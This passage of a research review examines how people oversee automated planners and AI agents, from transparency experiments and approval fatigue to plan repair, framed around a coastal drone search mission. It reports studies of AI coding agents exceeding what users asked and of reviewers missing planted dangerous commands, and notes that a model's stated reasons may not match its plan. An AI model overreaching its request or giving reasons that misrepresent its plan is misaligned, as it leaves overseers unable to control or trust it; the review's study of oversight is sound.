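A second experiment with the same planner, IMPACT, also favoured fuller displays. Stowers and colleagues compared three displays: reasons alone, reasons plus forecasts, and both of these plus statements of uncertainty. Those statements included an assumption the agent had made, such as that the vehicles would find a missing man quickly. Bhaskara reports that in an early version, published in 2016, people accepted correct advice least often with reasons alone and most often with all three kinds of information. They also rated the display with all three as the least usable. The early version gave no statistical tests, so chance may account for either result. The full paper, published in 2020, found that people used the agent more accurately without taking longer or having a higher workload, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) in *Transparency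 improves the accuracy of automation use*.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the SAT model, wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. Their claim covered IMPACT and the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers. It left out experiments that some of the same researchers had run with another agent, RoboLeader.

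RoboLeader helped participants guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. When something happened on the route, it could recommend a detour, and the participant accepted or refused. Participants also had to answer messages from their command and look out for threats. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe two experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In one, participants had information only about the route they were on. RoboLeader's message took one of three forms:

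| Message | Effect on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|
| "Change to convoy path recommended" | (comparison) |
| The same, plus a reason such as dense fog | Significantly less often |
| The same, plus the reason and the age of the report | No significant difference from the message without a reason |

Giving the reason helped, but adding the age of the report undid most of that benefit. Fog can lift in an hour, so the age could have been useful, but participants could not tell from the message how much an hour should matter. Wright and colleagues concluded that this ambiguity encouraged complacency.

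Unexpectedly, the group that accepted the fewest wrong recommendations also had the lowest trust scores and rated the interface least usable, according to Bhaskara. This group saw a reason but not the age of the report. The group that saw both had the highest trust scores. A vendor who chose the display operators liked best would probably have picked one that was worse for catching errors.

In the other RoboLeader experiment, participants also received information about the suggested detour. Showing the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more. Perhaps people who could examine the detour needed an explanation less. An officer with a good chart of the shore may likewise gain less from the software's reasons than an officer without one.

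Bhaskara also describes a 2015 study by Wright and colleagues in which participants chose routes for soldiers and, in one of its two experiments, a robot. The basic display coloured each stretch of road by how much energy or time it would take. People who also saw the reasons used less fuel than those who saw only the colours, and people who saw both the reasons and a forecast for the whole mission used an amount in between. Participants with either of the fuller displays also spent longer at each checkpoint, making this one of the few experiments in which transparency took measurable time.

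The most discouraging result comes from a later experiment by Bhaskara and several colleagues, published in 2021, on managing multiple uncrewed vehicles. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, greater transparency increased automation bias and lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity.

### Two hundred missions in Western Australia

A group at the University of Western Australia has run the longest series of such experiments on one task. In the version by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with a basic display and half with a fuller one. Two vehicles could reach a search area, and the better choice depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The weight of each factor changed between missions, and rain and other conditions along the route altered the vehicles' scores on these factors. Software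 called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as plan A, and students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other, plan B.

The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. The basic display showed which of the three qualities had the most weight. The fuller display also marked the better vehicle for each quality and used bar graphs to show how the Recommender had reached each score.

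A careful student could find the error in those graphs. If the software had ignored rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar. If it had miscalculated, the number above the bar was wrong. Students couldn't simply reject every plan with a visible fault, because 10% of the correct recommendations also contained an error too small to change the answer.

The fuller display had these effects:

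| Measure | Change with the fuller display |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant change |
| Sensitivity | Higher |
| Bias | Further towards agreeing |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

Six of these seven results look favourable or at least harmless, but the students caught no more wrong recommendations than before, although they had become better at recognising good advice. Two related experiments by the same research group, one with a second task to do at the same time and the other with time pressure, found a similar pattern. Sensitivity rose, but more because people accepted good advice than because they rejected bad advice.

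The shorter decision times are also ambiguous. The fuller display did sums that students would otherwise have done themselves, so they may have reached the same judgement with less effort, but they may also have skipped the check. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that greater transparency reduced both decision time and how much people verified the automation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft timed only correct decisions, so their figures can't show whether students also approved wrong plans faster.

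### Confidence labels

Half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the labels were accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft hoped the weaker label would prompt students to check the bar graphs when an error was most likely.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, time, workload or trust, but the students did use them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice and more correct advice, took longer and reported more workload. The weaker label made them readier to disagree, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong plans from correct ones, did not differ between the two labels. This happened with both displays.

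Students couldn't rely on the labels alone. About half the missions carried each label, so in 100 missions the advice was wrong about 5 times under "highly confident" and about 20 times under "somewhat confident". A student who rejected every plan labelled "somewhat confident" would catch 20 of the 25 errors but also reject 30 good plans, and would be right in 65 missions. A student who accepted every plan would be right in 75.

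Confidence labels work better when low confidence means the advice is usually wrong. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, software advised pilots about ice on their aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its average reliability. Some disagreed whenever confidence was low, which helped overall, though they also rejected the advice when it was right.

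If the machine has misread an order, the confidence label could mislead the officer. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that automation's stated confidence can be wrong when it has missed some information or has no access to it. If the gazetteer lists only the inland Karsa, for example, the officer would see the stronger label beside the wrong zone.

### Choosing how much to see

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that an officer might read explanations more carefully after asking for them. In two experiments, participants used a basic display, a fuller one, and a third arrangement that let them choose between the two on each mission. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than with either fixed display. They chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult.

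How difficult a plan looks is a poor guide to whether the software has misread the order. If the software leaves out a keep-out zone, the plan looks simpler because the routes no longer bend around the zone. An officer who opened the explanation only for plans that looked complicated would probably not open it for this one.

The importance of the mission did not affect how often people chose the fuller display either. Yet in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people on high-risk missions checked the automation more, reported a higher workload and rejected wrong advice more often. Higher stakes may lead people to check the information already on the screen more closely, without thinking to ask for more.

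The 2025 experiments also failed to repeat the main finding. The fuller display made people faster, but it did not improve accuracy even when everyone had to use it. The sample wasn't obviously too small. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that the first experiment had 73 students and 150 missions, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as those in the group's earlier work. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their experiments on this task, the fuller display improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. The pooled result deserves more weight than one failed replication, but the benefit may be smaller or less dependable than the earlier experiments suggested.

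Software can also warn people whose trust doesn't match the machine's performance. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested warnings that told such participants to take their time and check the display carefully. The warnings did not improve accuracy, with or without the fuller display, though the fuller display again helped on its own. A general instruction to be careful doesn't tell people where to look. An instruction such as "Find the village of Karsa on the map" would, but someone would have to know that Karsa was worth checking.

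### Why the results differ

Reviews of this research broadly support showing the machine's reasoning. In 2017 Bhaskara compared five sets of studies and found that showing reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably increase the benefit. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, later reviews, including a 2023 meta-analysis, indicate that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or raising their workload. Accuracy here includes accepting good advice, so higher average accuracy doesn't establish that people catch more errors.

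The results may vary partly because of what the added information contains. An explanation can expose an error only if something in it conflicts with what the reader knows. In Mercado's experiment, participants could compare the agent's reasons with the messages they had received. RoboLeader's time stamp gave participants a possible reason for doubt but no way to resolve it.

However, people can miss an error even when the screen shows what they need to spot it. The Western Australian graphs contained the evidence of every error, but correct rejections didn't rise. Students had to compare the symbols on the map with those above the bars to find a missed condition, and check a number to find a miscalculation. The graphs also put a green border around the vehicle that the Recommender considered better, and reading the border was much easier than checking the number. Removing the recommendation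 may not help, since Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

How often the machine is right also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people completed 120 missions with software that was either more or less reliable, and they knew which. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise what happened when the display became fuller:

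| Experiment | How often the advice was right | Effect of the fuller display on rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | 62.5% | More rejected |
| *Transparent Automated Advice*, less reliable software | Less often | More rejected |
| *Transparent Automated Advice*, more reliable software | More often | No improvement |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 75% | No change |

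The researchers suspect that people using the more reliable software didn't examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. Other work suggests that people become more likely to rely on automation once it is right more than about 70% of the time, which would fit the table. But the experiments also differed in their displays and errors, so reliability may not be the cause. If it is, explanations would help least when the software is reliable.

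Time pressure and other duties may also change the results. Confidence labels made little difference to students with only one task, but graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, have helped people who were also busy with something else. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that busy people depend more on such cues because they have less time to verify advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft examined whether a fuller display could protect accuracy when people had to hurry. With the fuller display, people were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they were also more inclined to agree with the advice. An officer with a launch time to meet might respond in the same way.

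### From two plans to an open-ended order

The 131 students in these experiments made about 26,000 decisions, each with a known right answer, which studies of real commanders cannot easily match. Shattuck and Woods had 32 episodes to judge, and two experienced officers might not have agreed about them. With so many decisions, researchers can distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to agree with the machine.

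But the Western Australian experiments did not test whether people notice a misread order. Students saw a mission statement on every trial, which the researchers included to make the task look realistic. It had no bearing on which vehicle was better, so a student could ignore every statement and still get a perfect score. The students were looking only for errors of calculation. Mercado's experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice a misread order, because a plan could be wrong if it didn't match the commander's intent.

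A student choosing between two plans also never has to correct an error. Plan B is right whenever plan A is wrong, so rejecting A solves the problem. Chen and colleagues list another possible outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides the machine but makes the wrong adjustment. On the coast, an officer might notice that the Karsa zone is missing and draw it around the wrong bay. The people who edited the language-model assistant's plans often failed to improve flawed ones, so a high correct rejection rate would not guarantee a good final plan.

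Students learned the Western Australian task from a 20-minute presentation, practised it 20 times without advice, and found out after each mission whether they and the Recommender had been right. An officer knows the coast far better than a student knows an invented map, which should make some errors easier to see. But the officer may not learn that a plan was wrong until morning, if at all, and so has less chance to find out what the software tends to miss.

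Studies of experts in more realistic settings, including ship navigation and nuclear power plant control, have generally found that transparency improves performance. These experts were often supervising automation and stepping in when needed, rather than judging one proposal at a time. Adding transparency in these settings can also change who does what, with unexpected effects on the whole system. This evidence makes it less likely that the benefits are limited to students, but it doesn't show how often experts would catch a machine's misreading of their own orders.

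A language model's stated reasons may not match its plan, a problem that these experiments largely avoided. Mercado's participants always received accurate supporting information, and the Western Australian graphs showed the calculation that had produced the advice, including its mistakes. If a model's stated reasons don't match its plan, the fuller display would only give the officer another reason to approve.

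## What confirmation costs and when approval reassures falsely

Most transparency experiments found that a fuller display didn't slow people down. But these experiments compared one display with another, and participants had to make a decision either way. An officer who adds a confirmation step uses time that other vehicles may need.

### How many vehicles one person can direct

Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Together they give the fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can direct:

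> fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each vehicle can work alone for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of interaction, one person can direct 11 vehicles, because ten work alone while the operator attends to one. If the operator must also spend a minute reviewing each vehicle's new plan, interaction time doubles and fan-out falls to 6. To bring it back to 11, the reviews would have to prevent enough mistakes for each vehicle to work alone for 20 minutes.

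The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, that they need help one at a time, and that the operator notices immediately when one does. With the number of vehicles it gives, the operator is also busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the operator in the example were busy no more than 70% of the time, they could direct about seven vehicles without the review and four with it.

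Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help:

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits one minute on average, fan-out with the review falls from 6 to about 4.

They tested the correction with 12 people, nine of them active-duty officers or members of an officer training programme. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Failure to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting when there were few changes of plan and 72% when there were many. Including the waiting lowered the predicted number of vehicles one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the software. Only three people used each of the four versions, so the percentages are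 rough.

One version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A plan preview that encourages an officer to keep improving the plan could have the same effect.

Other estimates of fan-out differ widely. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. In early experiments summarised in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. Researchers still use fan-out, for example to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 drones in *FleetScape* (2026).

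Confirming the coast order takes less of the officer's time than the formula implies, because the officer reviews one plan for all ten vehicles. Each vehicle's share of a one-minute review is six seconds, which would lower a fan-out of 11 only to about 10. The officer spends more time if each vehicle later requests its own approvals, such as permission to follow a particular boat.

### A break-even rule

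A confirmation step is worth having when the loss it prevents is larger than what it costs:

> chance of misreading × chance of detection × loss avoided > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongly rejected plans

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misreads 10% of orders, the officer catches half of the misreadings, and each one caught avoids a loss of 100 points. The confirmation step then saves an average of 5 points per order.

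The review loses 1 point for the officer's time and another for the later launch. The officer also rejects 5% of good plans, and each unnecessary rejection loses 20 points to replanning. Since 90% of plans are good, this adds 0.9 points to the expected loss (0.9 × 0.05 × 20). The total expected loss is 2.9 points, so the officer should confirm.

The step would no longer be worthwhile if the software misread fewer than about 6% of orders and the officer still caught half of the misreadings. It would also not be worthwhile if the software still misread 10% of orders but the officer caught fewer than 29% of the misreadings. A unit therefore has to know how often its officers catch errors before it can apply the rule.

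The chance of misreading should come from a unit's records of past orders, because the software can be confident and wrong.

The rule covers whether to confirm, but designers must also decide when. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues, who treated when to place checks within a task as a scheduling problem. Their 48 participants preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. On the coast, radio silence rules out checks along the way, so the officer must do all the checking before launch.

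### What an approval tells a commander

A commander who hears that an officer has approved a plan will usually have more confidence in it. How much more is justified depends on how many misreadings officers catch. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plans are misread and that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the 900 good ones:

| | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Misread plans approved | 50 | 5 |
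| Good plans approved | 855 | 855 |
| Share of approved plans that are misread | 5.5% | 0.6% |

If one plan in ten is wrong before review and reviewers catch half of the misreadings, about one approved plan in 18 will still be wrong. That is an improvement, but a commander who believes reviewers catch 95% of misreadings will expect only about one approved plan in 170 to be wrong.

False reassurance does harm when it leads someone to drop another safeguard. Suppose a second person, working from separate information, would catch 60 of the 100 misread plans. With that check alone, 40 would go ahead. If the unit introduces the officer's review and cancels that check because it now seems unnecessary, 50 go ahead. Keeping both would reduce the number to 20, provided that whether one person misses an error doesn't affect how likely the other is to miss it.

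### Evidence from people who approve all day

Software developers now approve large numbers of machine actions. AI coding agents write and run programs for them, and often stop to ask permission before running a command or opening a file.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so developers who reviewed code carefully were apparently no more careful about approving actions.

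The 61% figure may overstate how common the habit is. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and counted any developer who often approved even one type without close review. For individual types, the share of the whole sample who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Quick approval can also be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, most in the United States.

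Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users may be more likely both to hear of problems and to approve quickly. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the other developers for six of the seven types of action.

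Usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

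Anthropic published these figures to support replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared, so differences between long and short sessions could explain part of the decline.

Even so, a detection rate this low would change the earlier calculations. If officers caught only 13.6% of misread plans, about 9% of approved plans would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. By the break-even rule, the review would lose 2.9 points and gain only 1.4.

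Some approvals fail because the request gives people too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine without showing what the script does.

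Approval requests may also concern the wrong thing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers chose misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction as a reason for stepping in while an agent is working, while only 34% chose a risky command. A developer may approve twenty commands one by one without ever seeing a statement of their goal. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, much as a lieutenant does in a confirmation brief.

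People seem to engage more with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The rejection rate isn't the rate at which users find errors, because someone may reject a sound plan after changing their mind or thinking of a better approach.

### Habituation and the worn-down reviewer

Fatigue and habituation could each explain why people check less as requests accumulate. Fatigue lowers attention to everything, so rest should help. Habituation weakens the response to one repeated stimulus, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. A rested officer could still skim a restatement that has looked the same on forty earlier nights.

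Wu and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study of computer security warnings by Anderson and colleagues (2015), which found that people habituate less to warnings that change in appearance. A designer of the coast software might therefore vary which part of the restatement appears first. But an officer who knows where to find the deadline can check it quickly, and varying the order would slow that check.

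Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes beyond a single session. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, people get less practice at it, yet they must step in when the machine fails, which tends to be when the job is hardest. An officer who has approved search plans for two years without drawing one may no longer notice that a route passes too close to the beach.

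They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next error harder to notice. A vendor that tuned its restatements to win more approvals could unintentionally hide the second Karsa.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence about lost skills comes from other kinds of work, and nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating in a deployed agent. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference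 is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

There is some evidence that users adapt. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work longer without approval but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have shifted their attention from approving each step to watching for trouble, which the officer can't do under radio silence.

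### How far software work resembles military control

A developer may answer hundreds of permission requests in a day, most of them about harmless commands, and can often reverse a mistake. The officer reviews one plan before an irreversible launch. That review is closer to a developer's review of a plan, where people often object, than to a permission request. The figures on permission requests would become more relevant if a fleet in radio contact sent the officer a request about every suspicious boat.

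Developers of safety-critical systems did not report checking more carefully, so officers may not check more carefully either, even though they have training, a chain of command and more at stake. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people without software backgrounds also approved many actions that went beyond what they had asked an agent to do.

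The drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell resembles the officer's work more closely than any of these studies, but it measured waiting rather than how often people approved a wrong plan. The developer evidence can therefore show that repeated approval sometimes becomes automatic, but not how often military officers would notice a wrong plan.

### Confirming by consequence

The break-even rule leaves out the effect of repeated requests on how well the officer reviews each one. If ten trivial approvals in the evening lower the officer's chance of catching a misreading at launch from 50% to 40%, the expected loss at launch rises by 1 point (0.1 × 0.1 × 100), which is also the value of the time the launch review takes. Removing requests that matter little could therefore improve the officer's review of those that remain.

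A common proposal is to ask only when an action is serious or hard to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking each request green, yellow or red according to how easily the user could reverse the action. On the coast, the rules might be:

| Action | Can the officer undo it? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two drones' sectors at the quay | Yes | Makes the change and records it |
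| Move a keep-out zone at the quay | Yes, until launch | Shows the old and new zones on the map and asks |
| Launch under radio silence | No | Restates the whole order, shows the plan and waits |

The same change can be green before launch and red afterwards, so the software has to judge reversibility at the time of the action.

Yan tested rules of this kind with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action separately, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third group chose a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence.

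The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who approved each action, by 20 percentage points. Total time was not reliably lower once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

The 35 people who wrote the rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide later. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, as answering questions seemed to do in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. But Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't identify the cause.

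A commander could avoid part of this problem by setting firm rules before the mission, including some that forbid an action outright. The rules would still fail if the software relied on its own misreading to judge an action's consequences. If it mistakenly places Karsa in the hills, it will class a low flight over the shore as harmless. A safer rule would refer to physical facts, such as any flight below 150 metres within 2 kilometres of buildings, and take the buildings' locations from a source other than the gazetteer.

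A boundary can also replace individual requests for permission. Coding agents can run inside a sandbox, a space where their actions can't affect the rest of the computer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut its agent's permission requests by 84%. The equivalent on the coast is a stretch of sea where the boats may go anywhere without asking. This protects the village only if the boundary is in the right place, so the officer should use the attention saved on individual moves to check it.

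### Grouping, exceptions and silence

Related approvals take less time when they are requested together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. If six drone routes appear on one chart, the officer can compare them and see a gap between two sectors that six separate requests would hide.

A large group is also more likely to contain an error. If each of ten unrelated plans has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The software should therefore group items that the officer can judge by the same test, and let the officer reject one without rejecting the rest. Salerno and colleagues say that coding agents should similarly distinguish a user who rejects one action from one who rejects the whole approach. An officer who refuses Boat 3's route might want a different route for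 Boat 3, or no boats near that beach.

Showing only departures from a standard play saves even more reading. If the officer has used "search coastline" thirty times, the screen might list three lines: tonight's deadline, an extra keep-out zone and a lower altitude for fog. This works well for the misheard hour if reports are normally due at dawn, because 1600 would stand out. But it would hide the ranking of boats by current speed, which is part of the standard play. The officer would need to review the whole play in training and after any software update, and the screen should offer it in full when the mission's purpose is unusual.

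Software can also treat silence as consent. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones armed and fired at their targets unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The number of drones an operator was predicted to handle fell by 36% once the researchers counted the waiting caused by unnoticed problems, even though the automation should have reduced the time spent on each drone. Operators were still responsible for judging whether to fire, and someone who hasn't noticed that a drone needs attention can't be relied on to veto its next action.

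*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises that an agent pause when the user doesn't respond. That is the better default for anything hard to undo. For a small, reversible change, the software could go ahead if it gives a clear deadline:

> Boat 3 will move to the second quay at 2340 unless you object.

The officer's silence could mean agreement, but it could also mean that the officer is on the telephone or the message never arrived. The software should therefore start the countdown only after confirming that the message is on a screen someone is using. It can't confirm this once the fleet is at sea under radio silence, so it can't treat the officer's silence as consent then.

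## When the machine changes the plan after approval

The officer approves the plan at 2345, and five minutes later drone 3 fails on the quay. The preview was accurate, but the fleet can no longer carry out the plan it showed. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) says that a plan needs replacing when the world differs from what the planner expected or when the goals change. At sea, a drone may sight an unexpected boat, fog may slow the search, or a broken link may leave one vehicle unaware of what another has found.

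A planner that keeps computing after approval may find routes that finish ten minutes sooner, even though the old ones would still work. In that case, the software could keep the version the officer has seen.

### Branch, repair or fresh plan

The software can respond to the loss of drone 3 in three ways:

| Response | What the software does | What the officer has already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Take a branch | Follows the approved rule that the nearest drone takes over the sector | The rule, though perhaps not its effects |
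| Repair the plan | Gives the sector to drone 2 and leaves the rest alone | Most of the plan |
| Plan afresh | Works out new tasks for all the remaining vehicles | The goal and limits, but possibly none of the actions |

If the preview showed a branch, the machine needs no new approval to take it, because taking it carries out the approved plan. The other two responses produce something that was not in the approved plan.

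A repair made partway through a plan also has to account for what has already happened. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives the example of a traveller whose trip has to change after they have checked in a bag. The new plan has to include rechecking the bag as well as booking another flight. Similarly, a drone that has used half its battery may be unable to take over a whole sector.

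Repairing an approved plan usually preserves much more of it than replanning from scratch. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, using travel itineraries that a user had accepted before a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 346 cases with one disruption, both a full replanner and a repair program found a valid new itinerary. The replanner made 6.8 changes on average and kept 65% of the original, while the repair program made one change and kept 93%.

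The replanner had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so a designer could probably narrow that gap by adding one. When several bookings failed at once, the replanner with the best of three language models solved more cases than any other method.

Yuan and colleagues included 125 cases in which no itinerary could meet the request, and a method passed only if it reported the conflict. Success rates ranged from 48% to 100%, depending on the method and language model. Some failures may have been errors or timeouts. On the coast, software that can't find a plan within the officer's limits should report that rather than relax a limit to produce one.

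### Counting changed actions

Fox and colleagues call a new plan stable if it stays close to the old one. They measure the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

> distance = actions missing from the new plan + actions added to it

Suppose a smaller version of the coast plan has five jobs, and drone 3 fails:

| Job | Approved plan | Repaired plan | Fresh plan |
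|---|---|---|---|
| Search the north beach | Drone 1 | Drone 1 | Drone 2 |
| Search the middle beach | Drone 2 | Drone 2 | Drone 1 |
| Search the south beach | Drone 3 | Drone 2 | Drone 1 |
| Wait at the river mouth | Boat 1 | Boat 1 | Boat 3 |
| Carry the report | Boat 3 | Boat 3 | Boat 1 |

The repair removes one action ("drone 3 searches the south beach") and adds another, so its distance is 2. The fresh plan replaces all five actions, so its distance is 10. An officer who has checked the approved plan has much less to reread after the repair than after the fresh plan.

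The count weights every action equally. Suppose a drone's route has 20 waypoints. Moving ten of them 100 metres further out to sea gives a distance of 20, though the officer would hardly care, while moving one so that the drone crosses Karsa village gives a distance of only 2.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, point out two other gaps: the measure ignores the order of actions and the state in which the plan ends. If a boat should switch off its transponder and then leave the quay, reversing the two steps gives a distance of zero, although the boat would set out while still broadcasting. Their alternative finds the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, and counts everything outside it. They divide this count by the total number of actions in both plans, which gives 0.5 for the boat. They then combine it with the share of facts about the world that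 would differ at the end:

> proximity = 1 − ½ × difference in actions − ½ × difference in end state

The boat ends up at sea with its transponder off in either order, so the proximity score is 0.75, where 1 means identical. The score reveals the reversed steps, but it still rates the more dangerous drone route as closer to the approved one. If both routes bring the drone back to the quay, the route across the village scores 0.975 and the one with ten harmless changes scores 0.75.

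A designer might instead count broken commitments, such as a report that no longer arrives at the agreed time. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) found that similarity to the old plan and respect for commitments are poor substitutes for each other. The coast software should therefore show the officer how many actions have changed, so that the officer knows how much there is to reread. It should separately check whether any change affects a limit in the order, which is a better basis for deciding whether to ask the officer.

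### The value of keeping a plan

Even without a broken limit, changing a plan can cause trouble for people and machines that rely on it. In Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, this becomes a price per changed action:

> value of a new plan = value of its result − cost of working it out − price × distance from the old plan

The software calculates this value for the repaired plan and the new one, and chooses the plan with the higher value. If both are worth less than giving up or calling a human, it abandons the goal.

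In the five-job example, suppose the fresh plan finishes sooner, which is worth 3 points, and both plans take the same amount of computation. The fresh plan is 8 units further from the old plan than the repair is, so the repair is better if the penalty per unit of distance is above 0.375 points (3 ÷ 8). Under radio silence the penalty would be much higher, because the vehicles can't tell each other about a new plan. If boat 1 leaves the river mouth, a drone that expects to meet it there won't find it.

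A penalty for changing the plan matters more as planning takes less computation. Tewari shows that if computing a new plan took no effort, the only reason to keep a worse one would be that others depend on it. An optimiser with no such penalty would switch to every slightly better route it found, and the officer's preview would soon be out of date.

The shape of the plan affects how far a failure spreads. When one action fails at random, the number of actions that the software has to recheck is, on average:

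> 1 + (number of pairs in which one action depends on the other) ÷ (number of actions)

If 12 actions each depend on the one before, a failure at a random step invalidates an average of 6.5 actions, including the failed one. If they form four independent chains of three, the average is 2. Giving each drone its own sector and return route would therefore keep more of the approved plan valid after a fault.

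Small repairs can also add up. If the software is allowed to change up to three actions without asking, four repairs of two actions each are all within the limit, but together they could change up to eight actions. The software should compare each new version with the plan the officer approved, not with the previous version.

Tewari's results are mathematical, and the numerical tests check them under the model's assumptions. Neither shows how operators react to changed plans. Someone also has to choose the penalty, which applies equally to every action and so would not protect the village.

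### What an approval can cover

An officer can approve exact actions, a set of permitted variations, or a goal with limits. The choice determines when the software has to ask again:

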